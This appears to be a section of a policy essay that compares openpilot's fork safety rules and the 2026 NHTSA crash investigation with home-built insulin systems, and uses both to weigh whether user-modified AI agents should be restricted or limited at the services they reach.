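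This separation let comma.ai invite people to change the models, tuning and interface as long as they left panda and the driver monitoring alone. Its rules for forks now include these requirements:

- A fork must not disable or weaken the system that checks whether the driver is paying attention.
- It must not disable or weaken the checks on excessive steering, acceleration or braking.
- If its developers change the safety code, they must keep the full set of safety tests, pass them all and stop using the openpilot trademark.

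comma.ai bans forks that break its rules, and their users, from its servers. Some fork developers enforce the rules themselves. The developers of one fork set out forbidden changes in sunnypilot's *Prohibited Safety Modifications*, such as making the car accelerate again by itself when the driver releases the brake.

However, users banned by comma.ai lose its online services but can keep running the altered software in their cars. Apilot's README warns that comma.ai has put this fork on its unsafe list, probably because of changes to driver monitoring, and will ban the devices of users who upload data. The developers advise anyone with doubts not to install it, but they still offer it.

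### The crashes under investigation

On 21 September 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of openpilot and about 30,000 comma.ai devices over five crashes. In *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, Lambert (2026) reports that all five involved stopped or slow vehicles in the same lane. In total, two crashes killed three people and four injured 11. NHTSA's early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" those vehicles.

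In February 2026, a Toyota in Louisiana hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on, and two people in the Toyota's back seat died. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a third-party fork, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage. *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes* (Castillo, 2026) reports that NHTSA also wants to know whether other drivers were using forks.

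The cause is still uncertain. As 汽车商业评论 points out, a device can be switched on without controlling the car. Where the factory system handled the braking, that system could be at fault. It is also unclear whether FrogPilot's changes contributed to the Louisiana crash. NHTSA has given the number of devices but not the miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from its figures.

Factory systems fail in similar ways. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined two 2024 crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Fords with factory-fitted driver assistance hit stationary cars. Stopping people from modifying their cars wouldn't have prevented either crash.

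Even so, the openpilot crashes expose a gap in its safety model. Panda's limits guard against harmful actions, such as a sudden turn, but they can't help when the car fails to brake for a stopped vehicle. comma.ai wrote in its blog post that "doing nothing is always a safe option", but this is true only if the driver is paying attention and takes over. Limits on an action can also have drawbacks. IT之家 reports that comma.ai deliberately restricts how hard openpilot can brake and warns of poorer performance around stationary vehicles.

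Lambert reports that NHTSA compared comma.ai's warnings with its advertising. The company told drivers to stay alert, but it also advertised "hands free driving" and software that could run for hours without intervention. A safeguard that relies on people staying alert is weaker if the marketing gives them a reason not to.

An insulin program has to work while its user sleeps, so its developers tried to make each command safe without anyone watching. An agent that runs overnight needs the same kind of design. If its only protection is an owner who might step in, it shares openpilot's weakness of depending on human supervision, and it has no camera to check that the owner is there.

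### What regulators could do about openpilot

NHTSA can deal with a company, comma.ai, whereas the FDA had no company to deal with when volunteers published insulin code. After NHTSA intervened in 2016, comma.ai cancelled its first product. The agency can also demand information. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes a standing order that requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes.

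comma.ai's own report on the Louisiana crash stated that the device appeared to have been running third-party software. So a reporting duty on the company that sold the hardware helped reveal a crash involving somebody else's fork. A similar duty on mail services or AI suppliers could reveal agent incidents that owners would never report. It would still miss harm that the supplier didn't know about, and it could require suppliers to keep more records of what people do with their agents.

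Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory reporting essential to the agency's safety work. The openpilot case supports this, because NHTSA learned of the five crashes from mandatory reports, a consumer complaint and contact with the police. By contrast, the insulin projects could only ask users to report problems.

### Studying a community because it succeeded

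Researchers and journalists pay attention to home-built insulin systems partly because they worked. A group whose first members had been badly hurt might have stopped within months and left little to study.

Suppose ten groups of hobbyists build risky devices, and each group has a 30% chance of going five years without a publicised death. On average, three will have a clean record. People who study only those three may credit the record to precautions that all three took, even if the other seven took them too.

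Selection effects weaken some lessons more than others. The pump's maximum rate limits insulin and a temporary rate expires because of how the pump works, regardless of how well the community did. But the evidence that staged training, volunteer support or self-policing kept people safe is largely that a community with these practices had good results. It might have had good results without them, because its members were unusually careful or the devices they started with were already good.

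openpilot is a useful check because it had public code, independent limits and rules for forks, and people still died in cars that carried it. This shows that those precautions aren't always enough. It can't show that they don't help, since there might have been more crashes without them. It is also a selected case, chosen for this comparison partly because regulators are investigating it.

For a fairer test, researchers would choose projects regardless of how they turned out, such as every open-source project that controls a physical device and reached 1,000 users by a certain date. They could then see whether projects with a given precaution had fewer serious harms, though they would still have trouble counting the harms.

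### Permitting or restricting modification

Supporters of modification can argue that users see needs that manufacturers miss or are slow to meet. People with diabetes had automated insulin at home more than two years before they could buy it, and an adapted version of their code later became an approved product. A ban would have prevented this, and nobody would have noticed the loss. Users can also make a system safer, for example by adding a spending limit that an agent's developer left out. If only suppliers may change an agent, its users have to accept whatever permissions the supplier chooses.

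One objection to the comparison is that automated insulin systems have a large benefit and the alternative to using them is dangerous, while neither is true of most AI agents. Other developers can also read the insulin systems' code, but they can't read a language model in the same way. These differences justify more caution about what an agent may control, but they are a weaker reason to stop people from experimenting with one on a spare computer that contains nothing important.

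The best argument for restriction is that modified systems can harm people who never agreed to the risk. An adult can accept a risk to their own body or inbox, but the person who lost a place on a gym waiting list hadn't accepted any, and a modified car can hit anyone on the road. Diabettech makes the same distinction, saying that the right to fork covers your own insulin and "has never meant the right to change how somebody else's" gets dosed. Many insulin users are children, so even in that community the risk doesn't fall only on people who accepted it for themselves. Voluntary rules also do little to stop someone who wants to break them, as openpilot's forks show.

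Opponents of restriction can answer that modification is a poor guide to danger. An unmodified agent with access to a company's payroll can do more harm to others than a heavily modified one that sorts recipes, but a rule against changing the code would restrict only the recipe sorter. The rule would also be hard to enforce on people who already have a copy, and could discourage them from reporting faults.

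A more precise approach is to restrict what reaches other people, whichever software sends it. A bank can cap payments from any agent, and a mail service can hold mass mailings until the owner confirms them. This leaves people free to change their own software, and it suits agents better than insulin systems because so much of what an agent does passes through other people's services. But it also gives those services power over which agents people can use, and they could cite safety as an excuse to shut out competitors. The insulin movement began with a similar grievance against device manufacturers. Any rule that lets a service refuse dangerous requests would therefore also need to stop it from refusing safe ones just because a user built the agent.
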